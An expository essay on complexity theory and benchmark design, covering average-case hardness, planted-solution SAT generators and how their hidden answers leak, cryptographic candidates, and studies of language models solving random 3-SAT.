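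Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, tells a story about the teacher who asked the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge. He needs a problem that Gauss can't solve, and he must be able to show the class the answer afterwards. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, and whether Grouse can find such a problem depends on which one he lives in.

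| World | Can Grouse efficiently produce hard questions? | Can he produce their answers too? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No, because P = NP or something close to it | No |
| Heuristica | No: hard questions exist, but finding them is itself too hard | No |
| Pessiland | Yes | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes, with a one-way function |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes, and he can share the answer with another pupil by speaking openly in class |

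Impagliazzo considers **Pessiland** the worst of these worlds. Many problems there are hard on average, so people can't solve them, but there are no one-way functions, so cryptographers can't use the hardness. Grouse could pose a problem that defeats Gauss, but he couldn't solve it himself. A benchmark maker in Pessiland could write hard questions and check models' answers, but couldn't supply the answers in advance.

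Nobody knows which world is the real one. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that one-way functions imply problems that are hard on average, which in turn imply P ≠ NP, but that nobody can prove either converse. They and other researchers have also ruled out several standard ways of proving them.

Livne (2009), in *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness*, found limits on a general method that someone in Pessiland might still hope for, one that converts a program that samples hard questions into one that samples them with answers. If the new program may use only a number of random bits set by a fixed polynomial, then under plausible assumptions there is a hard problem and a way of sampling its questions for which no such program covers the same questions. Checking answers to Livne's problem takes slightly longer than polynomial time, so ordinary NP problems might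 still allow the conversion.

Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that, for NP as a whole, designing a more sophisticated generator is no better a way to get hard questions than choosing inputs uniformly at random. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain the result using one particular problem, which is to decide whether any certificate would make a given checking program accept a given input within a given time limit. If some algorithm can solve this problem for most random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average, for every distribution that an efficient program can sample.

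This result is about questions without answers and uses an artificial problem, so it doesn't mean that random 3-SAT formulas are as hard as any others. Bogdanov and Trevisan write that the theory has little to offer when both the problem and the distribution are natural. If any NP problem is hard on average for some efficient sampler, then so is every NP-complete problem, but its sampler may be very unnatural. Each of NPPC's problems may therefore have a generator that makes it hard on average, but that may not be the simple generator NPPC uses.

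### Hard for solvers with a time limit

Cryptography has stricter requirements than a benchmark does. A cipher has to resist attackers who spend far more time on it than its users do, but a benchmark maker can spend a week making items that models have an hour to answer. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) studied this easier case in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* and needed only a worst-case assumption.

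They started with a single program, A, that supposedly solves SAT in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, A must fail on some formulas that have solutions. Their procedure, which they call a "dreambreaker", finds such formulas for infinitely many sizes and gives a solution to each.

The procedure uses A to find formulas that A can't solve. It writes the statement "there is a solvable formula of size n that A fails to solve" as a larger formula and runs A on that. If A solves the larger formula, its answer contains a formula that A can't solve, together with a solution. If A fails although the statement is true, then the larger formula is one that A can't solve, but the procedure still needs a solution to it. Earlier researchers had found a way to produce the formulas, and Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan added a way to construct the solutions from A's results on other formulas.

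They then extended the method from one program to every program that runs within a chosen time limit, assuming that even algorithms using random numbers cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time. For infinitely many sizes, their sampler nearly always outputs a formula with a valid solution, and every solving program within the limit fails on that formula more than two-thirds of the time. The sampler takes longer than the limit.

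From this sampler they built **quasi-one-way functions**. Computing such a function may take more time than the solver has, but the solver must have time to check a proposed answer. Without the checking requirement, such functions would be easy to construct and theorists would learn nothing from them. In Impagliazzo's story, Grouse could spend a month preparing a problem, as long as Gauss had time to confirm the answer in class.

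In principle, then, a benchmark maker could generate hard items with answers known for certain even if one-way functions did not exist, provided it had more computing time than the models. The method is impractical because a formula describing a model's run would be far too long for the model to read. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for every token it writes, and the formula would need clauses for all of them.

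### Attacks on the leading candidates

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so a benchmark maker would have to choose a candidate and trust it. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that the only reason to think factoring was hard was that about twenty years of research had not produced a fast method. He added that the known methods had improved greatly in that time. Researchers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly.

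Problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the main alternative. For some of them, Miklós Ajtai and later researchers proved that random instances are as hard as the worst instances of a related problem. A generator can therefore produce hard instances at random, assuming only that the related problem is hard in the worst case. But the related problems are probably not NP-complete, so P ≠ NP would not show that they are hard.

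On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on some lattice problems. Its unreleased Claude models had found the attack, which needs a quantum computer and applies to structured lattices, whose extra regularities make encryption faster. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, the attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in n, one measure of the lattice's size.

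The attack doesn't threaten any system in use. CIRG estimates that using it to break even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards fix n at 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack becomes faster than older methods only at enormously larger sizes. A problem can therefore lose much of its theoretical hardness but remain just as hard at every size anyone uses.

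ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic describes lower long-term confidence in structured lattices and higher confidence in unstructured ones. The faster 3-SAT algorithms from October have also led to slightly better attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. None of these results rules out one-way functions, which require only that no polynomial-time attack exists.

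*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a method that Google DeepMind's AI agents found for factoring many numbers of the same length together. For 1,024-bit numbers, each additional number takes about one-thirtieth of the work that earlier techniques required. In Abadi and colleagues' game, the adversary gets one question at a time, but a benchmark might contain hundreds of products of equal length, and a solver could share much of the work between them.

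### Why cryptographic items make poor tests

A benchmark has to separate better solvers from worse ones, so some solvers must get some items right. A strong one-way function prevents this, because every efficient solver fails on nearly every large item. A generator with α = 0.2 could therefore be more useful for measurement than one with α = 0.99, and Abadi and colleagues' filtering would make the first generator less useful.

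Partial credit doesn't help much. Satisfying 79 of 80 clauses in a 3-SAT puzzle is at least a sign of progress, but a number that differs from the correct factor by one digit is a wrong answer. Good ciphers also give no indication that a guessed key is nearly right.

A maker could instead use a range of sizes, as the RSA challenge does. The factoring record was 768 bits in 2010, according to *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, and rose to 795 bits in 2019 and 829 bits in 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits in September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu used a known algorithm and about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, at an estimated cost of $414,000. AI coding agents helped write and tune the software, and Lu estimates that the main stage became about ten times cheaper. The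 engineering was impressive, but a solver's position on such a scale depends heavily on its budget.

Another option is to reveal most of the secret. If an item gives all but 20 bits of a key, a solver can find the rest in about a million tries, and each additional hidden bit doubles the work. The maker can therefore set the difficulty precisely. But any model that can run code can solve the item with a short loop, so the score mostly measures how long the loop is allowed to run.

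A solver can also make progress on a cipher without recovering any keys. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, announced two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a version of the widely used cipher AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that this attack improved on the best earlier ones by a factor of 200 to 800. According to the security company Keyfactor, it would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model would therefore still have scored zero on a benchmark that asked for seven-round AES keys.

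The other attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that human experts had been reviewing for more than two years. The model found the weakness in 60 hours for about $100,000. Against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack recovers keys within a few hours, and anyone can confirm this by running the code, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. Scores on a benchmark that required recovering those keys could have gone from zero to full marks because of one discovery.

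## When does a hidden answer give itself away?

When benchmark makers plant a solution in a 3-SAT item, they usually discard every random clause that the chosen assignment doesn't satisfy. The item never shows the assignment, but discarding those clauses leaves a pattern in the formula. A solver can often work out much of the assignment from that pattern before it starts searching.

### Counting signs

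Abadi and colleagues used this generator as an example of an insecure one. Three variables can form eight different clauses, since each variable can appear with or without a "not", and the generator picks at random one of the seven that the planted assignment satisfies. Suppose the planted assignment makes a, b and c all true. The generator then can't pick "not-a or not-b or not-c". Four of the remaining seven clauses contain a, and three contain not-a. So each time a variable appears, its sign matches its planted value with probability 4/7.

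The attack is a majority vote. Its guess for each variable is true if the variable appears more often without a "not" than with one, and false otherwise.

A formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses is close to the density at which random formulas are hardest. Each variable appears 12.81 times on average. Signs that match the hidden answer should outnumber the others by 12.81/7, or 1.83, with a standard deviation of about 3.58. That expected lead is 0.51 standard deviations, so by a normal approximation, a majority vote over a variable's signs has a 70% chance of being right. The vote should get about 70 of the 100 variables right, compared with 50 for blind guessing.

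With 100 clauses per variable, each variable appears 300 times. The expected lead is 42.9 and the standard deviation is 17.3, so the vote is right 99.3% of the time. On average, fewer than one variable per formula is wrong, and the first count recovers the entire assignment for roughly half of such formulas.

These percentages depend on the number of clauses per variable, so making the formula longer at the same density doesn't change them. But the attacker needs a somewhat higher density in longer formulas to get every variable right. Abadi and colleagues proved that k × n ln n clauses are enough for n variables, where k is a suitable constant. The same normal approximation gives a k of about 33.

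A benchmark problem would rarely include 10,000 clauses, and an assignment with 70 of 100 variables correct is not a solution. But it is a good starting point for a local search program, which begins with a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to repair broken clauses. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) reports that formulas planted in this way are often not difficult to solve, even with relatively few clauses.

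Planting also changes which formulas the generator tends to produce. A formula with 1,000 solutions can arise from 1,000 different planted assignments, so the generator is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as a formula with only one solution. The formula with more solutions will usually be easier to solve.

### Balancing the signs

An obvious repair is to require every clause to contain at least one true literal (a variable with its sign, such as not-a) and at least one false one. This leaves six patterns of true and false, and each literal is true in three of them, so counting signs no longer reveals anything.

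Pairs of variables still reveal the planted assignment. In four of the six patterns, the first two literals have opposite truth values, and the same holds for any other pair. If two variables have the same planted value, their signs will therefore differ in about two-thirds of the clauses they share. If their planted values differ, their signs will usually match. Enough of these comparisons narrow the answer to the planted assignment and its exact opposite, both of which satisfy every clause. Abadi and colleagues' version of this attack needs about n² ln n clauses, because each pair of variables has to appear together many times.

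A generator can also balance the pairs by requiring an odd number of true literals in each clause, either one or three, which leaves four patterns. Any two literals are then equally likely to be both true, both false, or one of each in either order. A solver that uses only two variables at a time therefore gets no information about the hidden answer.

Feldman and colleagues generalized this progression into a measure called *distribution complexity*, r. It is the smallest number of literals in a clause that a solver must examine together to detect any departure from chance. It equals 1 for the seven-pattern generator, 2 for the six-pattern one and 3 for the four-pattern one.

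| Patterns the generator allows | r | What reveals the assignment | Clauses needed, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one true literal (7) | 1 | Counting each variable's signs | n |
| At least one true and one false (6) | 2 | Comparing pairs of variables | n² by direct counting, n by better methods |
| An odd number of true literals (4) | 3 | Statistics on triples, or solving equations | n^1.5 by statistics, n by equations |

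The measure determines roughly how many clauses a large class of algorithms, called *statistical algorithms*, needs. These algorithms only estimate averages over the clauses, such as how often a variable appears with a "not", instead of working with individual clauses. Many standard optimisation methods work this way or have versions that do. For r of at least 2, Feldman and colleagues proved that efficient statistical algorithms need about n^(r/2) clauses even to tell a planted formula from a random one, and that one such algorithm can find the plant with roughly that number. With 10,000 variables and r = 3, this is about a million clauses, or 100 per variable. The proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, but it applies only to statistical algorithms.

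### The equations behind an XOR clause

The four-pattern generator is very weak against one such algorithm. "An odd number of these three literals is true" is an XOR constraint, a linear equation in arithmetic where only odd and even matter. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not-c" requires a + b + (1 − c) to be odd, so a + b + c must be even. The planted assignment satisfies one such equation for every clause.

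A solver can therefore treat the formula as a list of equations and use Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time. For 427 equations in 100 unknowns, this takes a few million simple steps. Any solution it finds makes an odd number of literals true in each clause, so at least one is true and the clause is satisfied.

Statistical methods miss the hidden answer because the information about it is in exact combinations of particular clauses. Adding two equations that share a variable removes that variable, but averaging over thousands of clauses mostly destroys the connection between individual clauses.

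Feldman and colleagues point out that a small fraction of purely random clauses will block the algebraic attack. A few wrong equations make Gaussian elimination fail, because it cannot identify which ones are wrong. But a purely random clause has a one in eight chance of being false under the planted assignment. If the maker adds more than a few, they can no longer guarantee that the formula has a solution, and can only ask for an assignment that satisfies nearly every clause.

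With three literals per clause, the maker cannot avoid this choice. If single signs and pairs of signs are both perfectly balanced, and the planted assignment satisfies every clause, then the clauses must use the four XOR patterns with equal probability. Any other planting either reveals information about the answer through counts of one or two variables or risks producing clauses that the planted assignment doesn't satisfy.

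Clauses with four literals give the generator more options. Suppose it gives weight 4 to the pattern with four true literals, 1 to each pattern with three, 2 to each with two, 3 to each with one, and 0 to the pattern with none. Single signs and pairs then balance exactly, the planted assignment satisfies every clause, and no linear equation holds for all the allowed patterns. The distribution complexity is 3. This rules out both simple attacks, but it doesn't prove that the formulas are hard.

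### When larger numbers make the puzzle easier

Abadi and colleagues' other example is subset sum. The generator draws n whole numbers at random between 1 and some limit B, secretly chooses some of them, and publishes all n numbers along with the total of the chosen ones. The task is to find which numbers add up to that total.

When B is small, the method that solves NPPC's Partition items works here too. Raising B makes the list of reachable totals too long for that method, but it also makes the secret choice easier to find using a lattice. Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko showed how to convert the puzzle into a lattice in which the secret choice corresponds to a point unusually close to the origin.

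The construction gives each of the n numbers its own coordinate, which records how many times a combination uses it. A final coordinate records the difference between the combination's sum and the published total, multiplied by a large constant. The secret choice uses each number at most once and sums to the total exactly, so its coordinates are all 0 or 1, the last is 0, and its distance from the origin is at most √n. If B is very large, almost no other combination with small coordinates sums to the total by coincidence, so LLL, a method that replaces a lattice's long basis vectors with shorter ones, will almost certainly find the secret.

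The difficult cases lie between these extremes, where each number has about n binary digits. A benchmark maker who assumed that bigger numbers meant harder items would increase them past this range and end up with easy items.

### Why random formulas are hardest near 4.27

Satisfiability problems are also hardest in the middle range, even when no solution is planted. If a generator draws clauses at random, the result depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. A solver soon finds a solution when there are few clauses, because nearly every formula has many solutions. With many clauses, almost no formula has a solution, and the solver soon runs into contradictions. The shift from solvable to unsolvable formulas becomes sharper as formulas get longer, and for 3-SAT it happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

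A simple calculation shows why there must be such a point, but overestimates it. Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below one at 5.19 clauses per variable. Most formulas already have no solutions at a lower ratio, but a few with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average above one. The figure of 4.27 comes from statistical physics methods and experiments.

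Solvers take longest close to this point, where they can set many variables before discovering that an early choice was wrong. Below it, rules of thumb usually lead to a solution, and above it, a wrong guess fails quickly. This is called the *easy-hard-easy pattern*. NPPC's largest 3-SAT items have a density of 1, deep in the first easy region.

A benchmark maker who wants solvable formulas near 4.27 clauses per variable can generate random ones and use a solver to discard those with no solution, but this limits the benchmark to formulas the solver can handle. Planting a solution avoids that limit. The planted solution remains valid however many clauses the generator adds, but each new clause gives more evidence about what it is.

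### Planting quietly

For some other puzzles, the most natural way to plant an answer leaves almost no trace. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) calls this *quiet planting* and demonstrates it on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The generator gives every point a random colour, then adds random links between points of different colours.

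In 3-SAT, a variable's signs hint at its value, but in colouring a point's links give no similar hint of its colour, because the rules treat all colours alike. Krzakala and Zdeborová tested this with belief propagation, an algorithm that estimates the probability of each colour at each point and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring points. If the links are sparse enough, the estimates settle at equal probabilities for all colours, as they do when no colouring is planted.

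The planted colouring becomes detectable when the average number of links per point exceeds (q − 1)², where q is the number of colours, so the limit for five colours is 16. Random networks stop being colourable at a somewhat lower average. Between the two limits, a planted network is guaranteed to have a colouring, but belief propagation can't find it. Krzakala and Zdeborová also tried simulated annealing and several other leading methods in this range, and none found a colouring in polynomial time. With three colours the hard range disappears, and their analysis suggests that planted instances are easy at every density. A benchmark maker using this generator should therefore avoid three-colour puzzles.

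Their results do not cover random satisfiability, because its signs already push belief propagation away from even probabilities. In a second paper, *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009) extended the method to puzzles in which changing one variable in a solution always breaks a constraint. One example requires exactly one of the three variables in each constraint to be true. Above a certain density, such puzzles almost always have just one solution (or two, if the rules are symmetrical), and part of that range is also hard for the known fast methods. An answer key would then be nearly complete as well as sound. However, these puzzles may be easier than ordinary satisfiability for solvers that search exhaustively, because each choice forces more of the others.

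### Hiding several solutions at once

A heuristic may do well on a test with one planted solution, or several almost identical ones, because it happens to search the right area. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method for quietly planting more than two solutions that differ from one another in whatever ways the maker chooses.

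The standard generator picks a clause's variables independently of its pattern of true and false literals, which is a problem when the formula is meant to have two solutions. If some clauses have only one literal that is true under the first solution, then sooner or later the two solutions will disagree on that literal's variable and agree on the variables of the two false literals, so the second solution will fail the clause. Ahmadi and colleagues instead let the pattern depend on which variables the generator has drawn.

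They choose the patterns with an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings in which any two differ in at least r places. With 2ᵗ strings, each as long as a clause, the generator can plant up to 2ᵗ − 1 solutions and hide them from statistical algorithms up to about n^(r/2) clauses. For clauses of seven literals, a standard code has 16 strings that differ in at least three places, so the generator could plant 15 solutions that stay hidden up to about n^1.5 clauses. A single solution could stay hidden up to n^3.5, so planting the extra solutions considerably reduces the protection.

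Methods based on Gaussian elimination still solve the formulas unless the maker adds noise. A research programme of the US defence agency DARPA has used the formulas to test solvers, and Ahmadi and colleagues report that they were among the hardest instances generated for the programme.

### Solvers that recognise the construction

Another way to keep a hidden answer from leaking is to plant a factoring problem by writing the multiplication of two primes as a formula. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) proposes such formulas as tests for solvers. Attacks on random planted clauses don't apply directly, because the clauses in these formulas follow the steps of a multiplication.

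But a solver may recognise those steps. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average of $37 each. One family encodes the multiplication of two numbers with a given product, and some of its formulas may have scrambled variables. The agent's solver for this family reconstructs the multiplication, reads off the product, factors it directly and converts the factors back into an assignment. On the four formulas held back for testing, its running-time score was 917 times better than that of the best general solver for the family, but it was slower overall when the time to check its output was included.

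The agents found much less to exploit in purely random formulas. The best solver they wrote for a family of 872 random formulas improved the time score by a factor of only 1.5, although it solved 117 of the 175 held-out formulas, compared with 86 for the general solver.

If test-takers can write code, a planted multiplication is no harder to solve than factoring the product. A formula containing a 20-digit product may have thousands of clauses, but a program that recovers the product can factor it in well under a second.

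### Language models across the threshold

Several researchers have tested whether language models also struggle most near 4.27 clauses per variable. They used random formulas without planted solutions and labeled them with a solver.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) sampled about 6,000 formulas from a set of 60,000. Some prompts gave the formula directly. Others turned it into a menu puzzle, where each clause became a diner who would be satisfied if the order included at least one dish they liked or left out at least one they disliked. GPT-4 did well at low and high clause densities, but at densities in between, its accuracy at finding solutions fell to about 10%. The other models got worse as clauses were added and did not recover. They concluded that language models could not truly reason.

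A year later, the same team tested newer models on about 5,000 formulas and reached a different verdict on one of them, DeepSeek-R1 (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*). GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 again dropped to around 10% in the hard region, but DeepSeek-R1 did better there than the others on easy formulas. Its written reasoning showed it trying values, finding contradictions and going back to earlier choices. It also made clerical mistakes, such as checking 47 clauses out of 48, and sometimes stopped before trying every possibility.

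The dip in accuracy is weaker evidence of search than it looks. The formulas had at most 10 variables, so there were at most 1,024 possible assignments. With 10 variables and 20 clauses, about 71 assignments work on average, so a rough attempt has a fair chance of finding one. With 43 clauses, about three work. With 110 clauses, there is almost never a solution, so a model can score well by answering "no solution" whenever there are many clauses. Hazra and colleagues recognise that models may use such cues. A model that combined rough attempts with this guess would also show an easy-hard-easy pattern, without any systematic search.

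Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, used larger formulas and found no such pattern. They gave twelve models formulas with 75 variables at densities from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 formulas at each density. Most models answered "satisfiable" for nearly every formula. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at a density of 3.5 and close to zero at 5 and above, where almost no formula has a solution. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as density rose, but this rate fell much more gradually than the actual share of satisfiable formulas.

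To keep models from scoring well by guessing, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of formulas. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with a small change, such as reversing one sign or deleting one clause. A model got credit only if it classified both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this test, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50. The 35% covers only about a fifth of the attempts, because most of the others ran out of time, and the ones that finished may have been easier. Models not designed for extended reasoning generally scored below 20% with 25 or more variables. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results don't show where current models would fail. The pairing method is still useful because it keeps a model from seeming capable just because it tends to answer "satisfiable".

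### A current benchmark's planted formulas

In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues describe a planting procedure that can be checked against this theory. Their generator chooses an assignment, picks the variables for each clause and decides every sign by a coin toss. If the planted assignment fails a clause, the generator changes one of the clause's literals, chosen at random, to make it true.

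Choosing signs by coin toss and then repairing violated clauses leaks less about the planted answer than drawing from the seven allowed patterns. In a three-literal clause, a coin toss makes a sign match its planted value half the time. One clause in eight needs repair, and the repair changes a given literal one time in three, which adds 1/24 to the probability of a match. Signs therefore match with probability 13/24, or 54%, compared with 57% for the seven-pattern method. An attacker counting signs would need about three times as many clauses to reach the same accuracy.

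The appendix that describes this procedure lists sizes from 4 to 12 variables, compared with 3 to 8 elsewhere in the paper. With 12 variables and 48 clauses, each variable appears 12 times, and a majority vote would get only about 61% of the variables right, so counting signs would rarely solve such an item. A program could instead solve it by trying all 4,096 assignments.

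## Which instances can an efficient generator not produce?

A generator that plants an assignment can produce every satisfiable 3-SAT formula, because it might choose one of the formula's solutions and then draw exactly that formula's clauses. Nobody has an efficient generator that does the same for formulas with no solution. Some of these are easy to make, for example by hiding all eight possible clauses on three variables among thousands of others. But that method produces only formulas with a small contradiction, and many unsatisfiable formulas don't have one.

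This gap affects any benchmark that asks whether a solution exists. Pati and colleagues got their "no solution" labels from a solver, which limited them to items the solver could finish. To include other items, a benchmark maker has to construct questions that are known in advance to have no solution, and there is a theoretical reason to think that this can't work for all formulas.

### The random bits are a certificate

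*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that if NP ≠ coNP, a polynomial-time generator that labels each yes-or-no question correctly cannot produce every instance of an NP-hard problem. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, coNP would equal both.

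A generator's random bits determine its output. Suppose that a string of bits r makes it print a formula F with the label "no solution". Since the generator never mislabels a formula, r is a proof that F has no solution. Anyone can check this proof in polynomial time by running the generator on r and confirming that it prints F with that label. If the generator could print every unsatisfiable formula, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of this kind. Unsatisfiability would then be in NP, and NP would equal coNP.

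The same argument works for "yes" labels. Both answers therefore have short certificates for the formulas that the generator can print, which is the defining property of the class NP ∩ coNP. This is what Yehuda and colleagues mean when they describe the generator as sampling from an easier sub-problem. The argument covers only formulas that the generator can print, because the bits are not a certificate for any other formula.

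Patching the generator doesn't help, because it must miss infinitely many formulas. If it missed only a finite number, its maker could cover everything by adding them from a stored list. Adding a second generator doesn't help either, because a program that runs one of the two at random is itself an efficient generator and has the same limit.

Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999) had already proved a theorem closely related to this one in *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*. Their generators can print every instance and attach a solution whenever one exists. If an NP-complete problem had such a generator, NP would equal coNP, because any bits that make the generator print an instance without a solution would prove that the instance has none.

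### "Easier" does not mean easy

Nobody knows how to solve every problem in NP ∩ coNP efficiently. One example is deciding whether a number has a factor in a given range. The factorisation 8,051 = 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80, since 83 and 97 are both prime. The same factorisation proves that it does have a factor between 2 and 90. A computer can quickly multiply the factors and test that they are prime, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. For large numbers, though, nobody has published an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

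Karg and colleagues describe a factoring generator that can produce every whole number above 1, each at a frequency fairly close to its natural one. Half the time, it draws a random number and keeps it if it is prime. The other half, it draws a random prime and another random number, and prints their product with the prime as a known factor. So a generator can cover every instance of a problem even if nobody can solve some of them.

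The theorem is also consistent with hard planted items. For example, a formula can encode the multiplication of two secret primes. Every such formula has a solution, so a program that always answers "yes" is always right about whether one exists, but finding the solution still requires factoring the product. NPPC requires a model to find solutions and contains only solvable instances, so the theorem doesn't limit how hard its items can be.

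Even instances known to have no solution can be hard for ordinary solvers. A well-known family of formulas describes putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. These formulas are easy to write and clearly have no solution, but standard SAT solvers take exponential time to prove it because they don't use counting arguments.

The theorem assumes that labels are never wrong, but a benchmark can tolerate rare errors. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 random clauses on 100 variables and always labels the result "no solution". The average number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, so fewer than one formula in 10²⁷ has any. A benchmark maker could accept that error rate, but a model could get the label right just by counting clauses. To prevent this, the maker would have to mix in planted formulas of the same density, which a model might then recognize from the statistical traces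 of planting.

*Roughly Polynomial Time* (Faragó, 2016) shows how easy the generated sub-problem can be. It gives a method for generating guaranteed "yes" and "no" instances of every known natural NP-complete problem. For 3-SAT, the method starts with an artificial companion problem about strings of 0s and 1s. The answer for a string is "yes" if it has an odd number of 1s, or if it consists of a satisfiable formula written twice in a row. The doubled strings make the companion problem as hard as 3-SAT. A theorem from the 1970s then gives a fast, reversible translation that pairs each string with a 3-SAT instance with the same answer.

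Faragó's generator draws a random string of odd length, which can't be a doubled string. It flips one bit if necessary to make the number of 1s odd for "yes" or even for "no", then translates the string into an instance of 3-SAT. This produces an enormous number of instances whose labels are certain to be correct. But even though the problem is NP-complete and the instances can be arbitrarily large, every one is easy because a solver can translate it back and count the 1s.

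### Being possible is not the same as being likely

The theorem by Yehuda and colleagues is about which instances a generator can ever produce, not how often it produces them. A generator could miss infinitely many formulas, none of which anyone would want to test. Another might be able to produce every formula but output easy ones almost every time.

Karg and colleagues describe a stricter standard that Osamu Watanabe proposed in 1994. A generator must be able to produce every solvable instance together with a solution, and must not produce any instance much less often than it occurs naturally. Such a generator is useful for finding errors. Suppose an algorithm fails on 5% of solvable instances, and the generator produces each instance at no less than a tenth of its natural frequency. Each generated item then has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing a failure, so a test of 600 items has about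 a 95% chance of catching one. Without the frequency guarantee, even a much longer test could miss the problem.

Watanabe proved that some NP search problems have no efficient generator unless two exponential-time classes, RE and NE, are equal, which theorists consider unlikely. The proof uses problems with only one possible question of each length. A generator normally has an advantage over a solver because it can choose a question that suits its answer, but here it has no choice of question and must solve the one it is given.

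Yehuda and colleagues also tested the effects of a generator's bias. They used conjunctive query containment, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether every result of one database query must also be a result of another, whatever the database contains. They trained a neural network on generated items, and it was much more accurate on a test set from the same generator than on two other test sets, which a solver had labelled.

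The experiment is a good warning against testing a model only on its training generator's output, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. Networks often do worse when test data differ from training data, and they would do so even if NP equalled coNP. The result also dates from 2020 and covers only a network trained for a single task.

People still generate training data this way. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a method that builds formulas with certified labels without running a solver. It generated data orders of magnitude faster than solver-based labelling and improved the neural networks trained on it. If the method runs in polynomial time and its labels are always right, it must miss infinitely many formulas, assuming NP ≠ coNP. But it also matches the formulas to the structure of the networks' test benchmark, which probably matters more for training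 than complete coverage.

### What every efficient generator has in common

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, approached the question from software testing, where programmers feed random inputs to a program to find bugs. A generator that cannot produce some valid input will miss any bug that only this input triggers. They therefore call a set efficiently generable only if some polynomial-time program can print every member and never prints anything else.

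If an efficient generator can produce every member of a set and nothing else, the set must be in NP, because the random bits used to generate a member serve as proof that it belongs. An efficient generator can produce exactly the satisfiable formulas, even though deciding whether a given formula is satisfiable is NP-complete.

Yu and colleagues also proved that a set is efficiently generable exactly when it has a **certificate scheme**, which is a pair of efficient programs. The first draws a certificate, and the second draws a random instance that the certificate proves is in the set. For 3-SAT, the first program picks an assignment and the second picks clauses that the assignment satisfies. For networks with a guaranteed route between two points, the first picks a route and the second adds other links at random.

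A certificate scheme gives a generator, since a maker can run the scheme's two programs in order. Conversely, Yu and colleagues turn a generator into a scheme by using the generator's random bits as the certificate. The second program then runs the generator on those bits, so in this sense every efficient generator plants a certificate.

However, the certificate a generator plants may not be usable as an answer. A generator might output only satisfiable formulas without having a satisfying assignment for any of them. The random bits it used to produce a formula would prove that a solution exists, but they wouldn't reveal one. A benchmark that asks for the assignment needs a generator that plants the assignment itself.

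Yu and colleagues prove that no efficient generator can cover all unsatisfiable formulas unless NP = coNP, because such a generator would put unsatisfiability in NP. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that no such generator exists unless P = NP. The proof does not establish this, since nobody has shown that NP = coNP implies P = NP.

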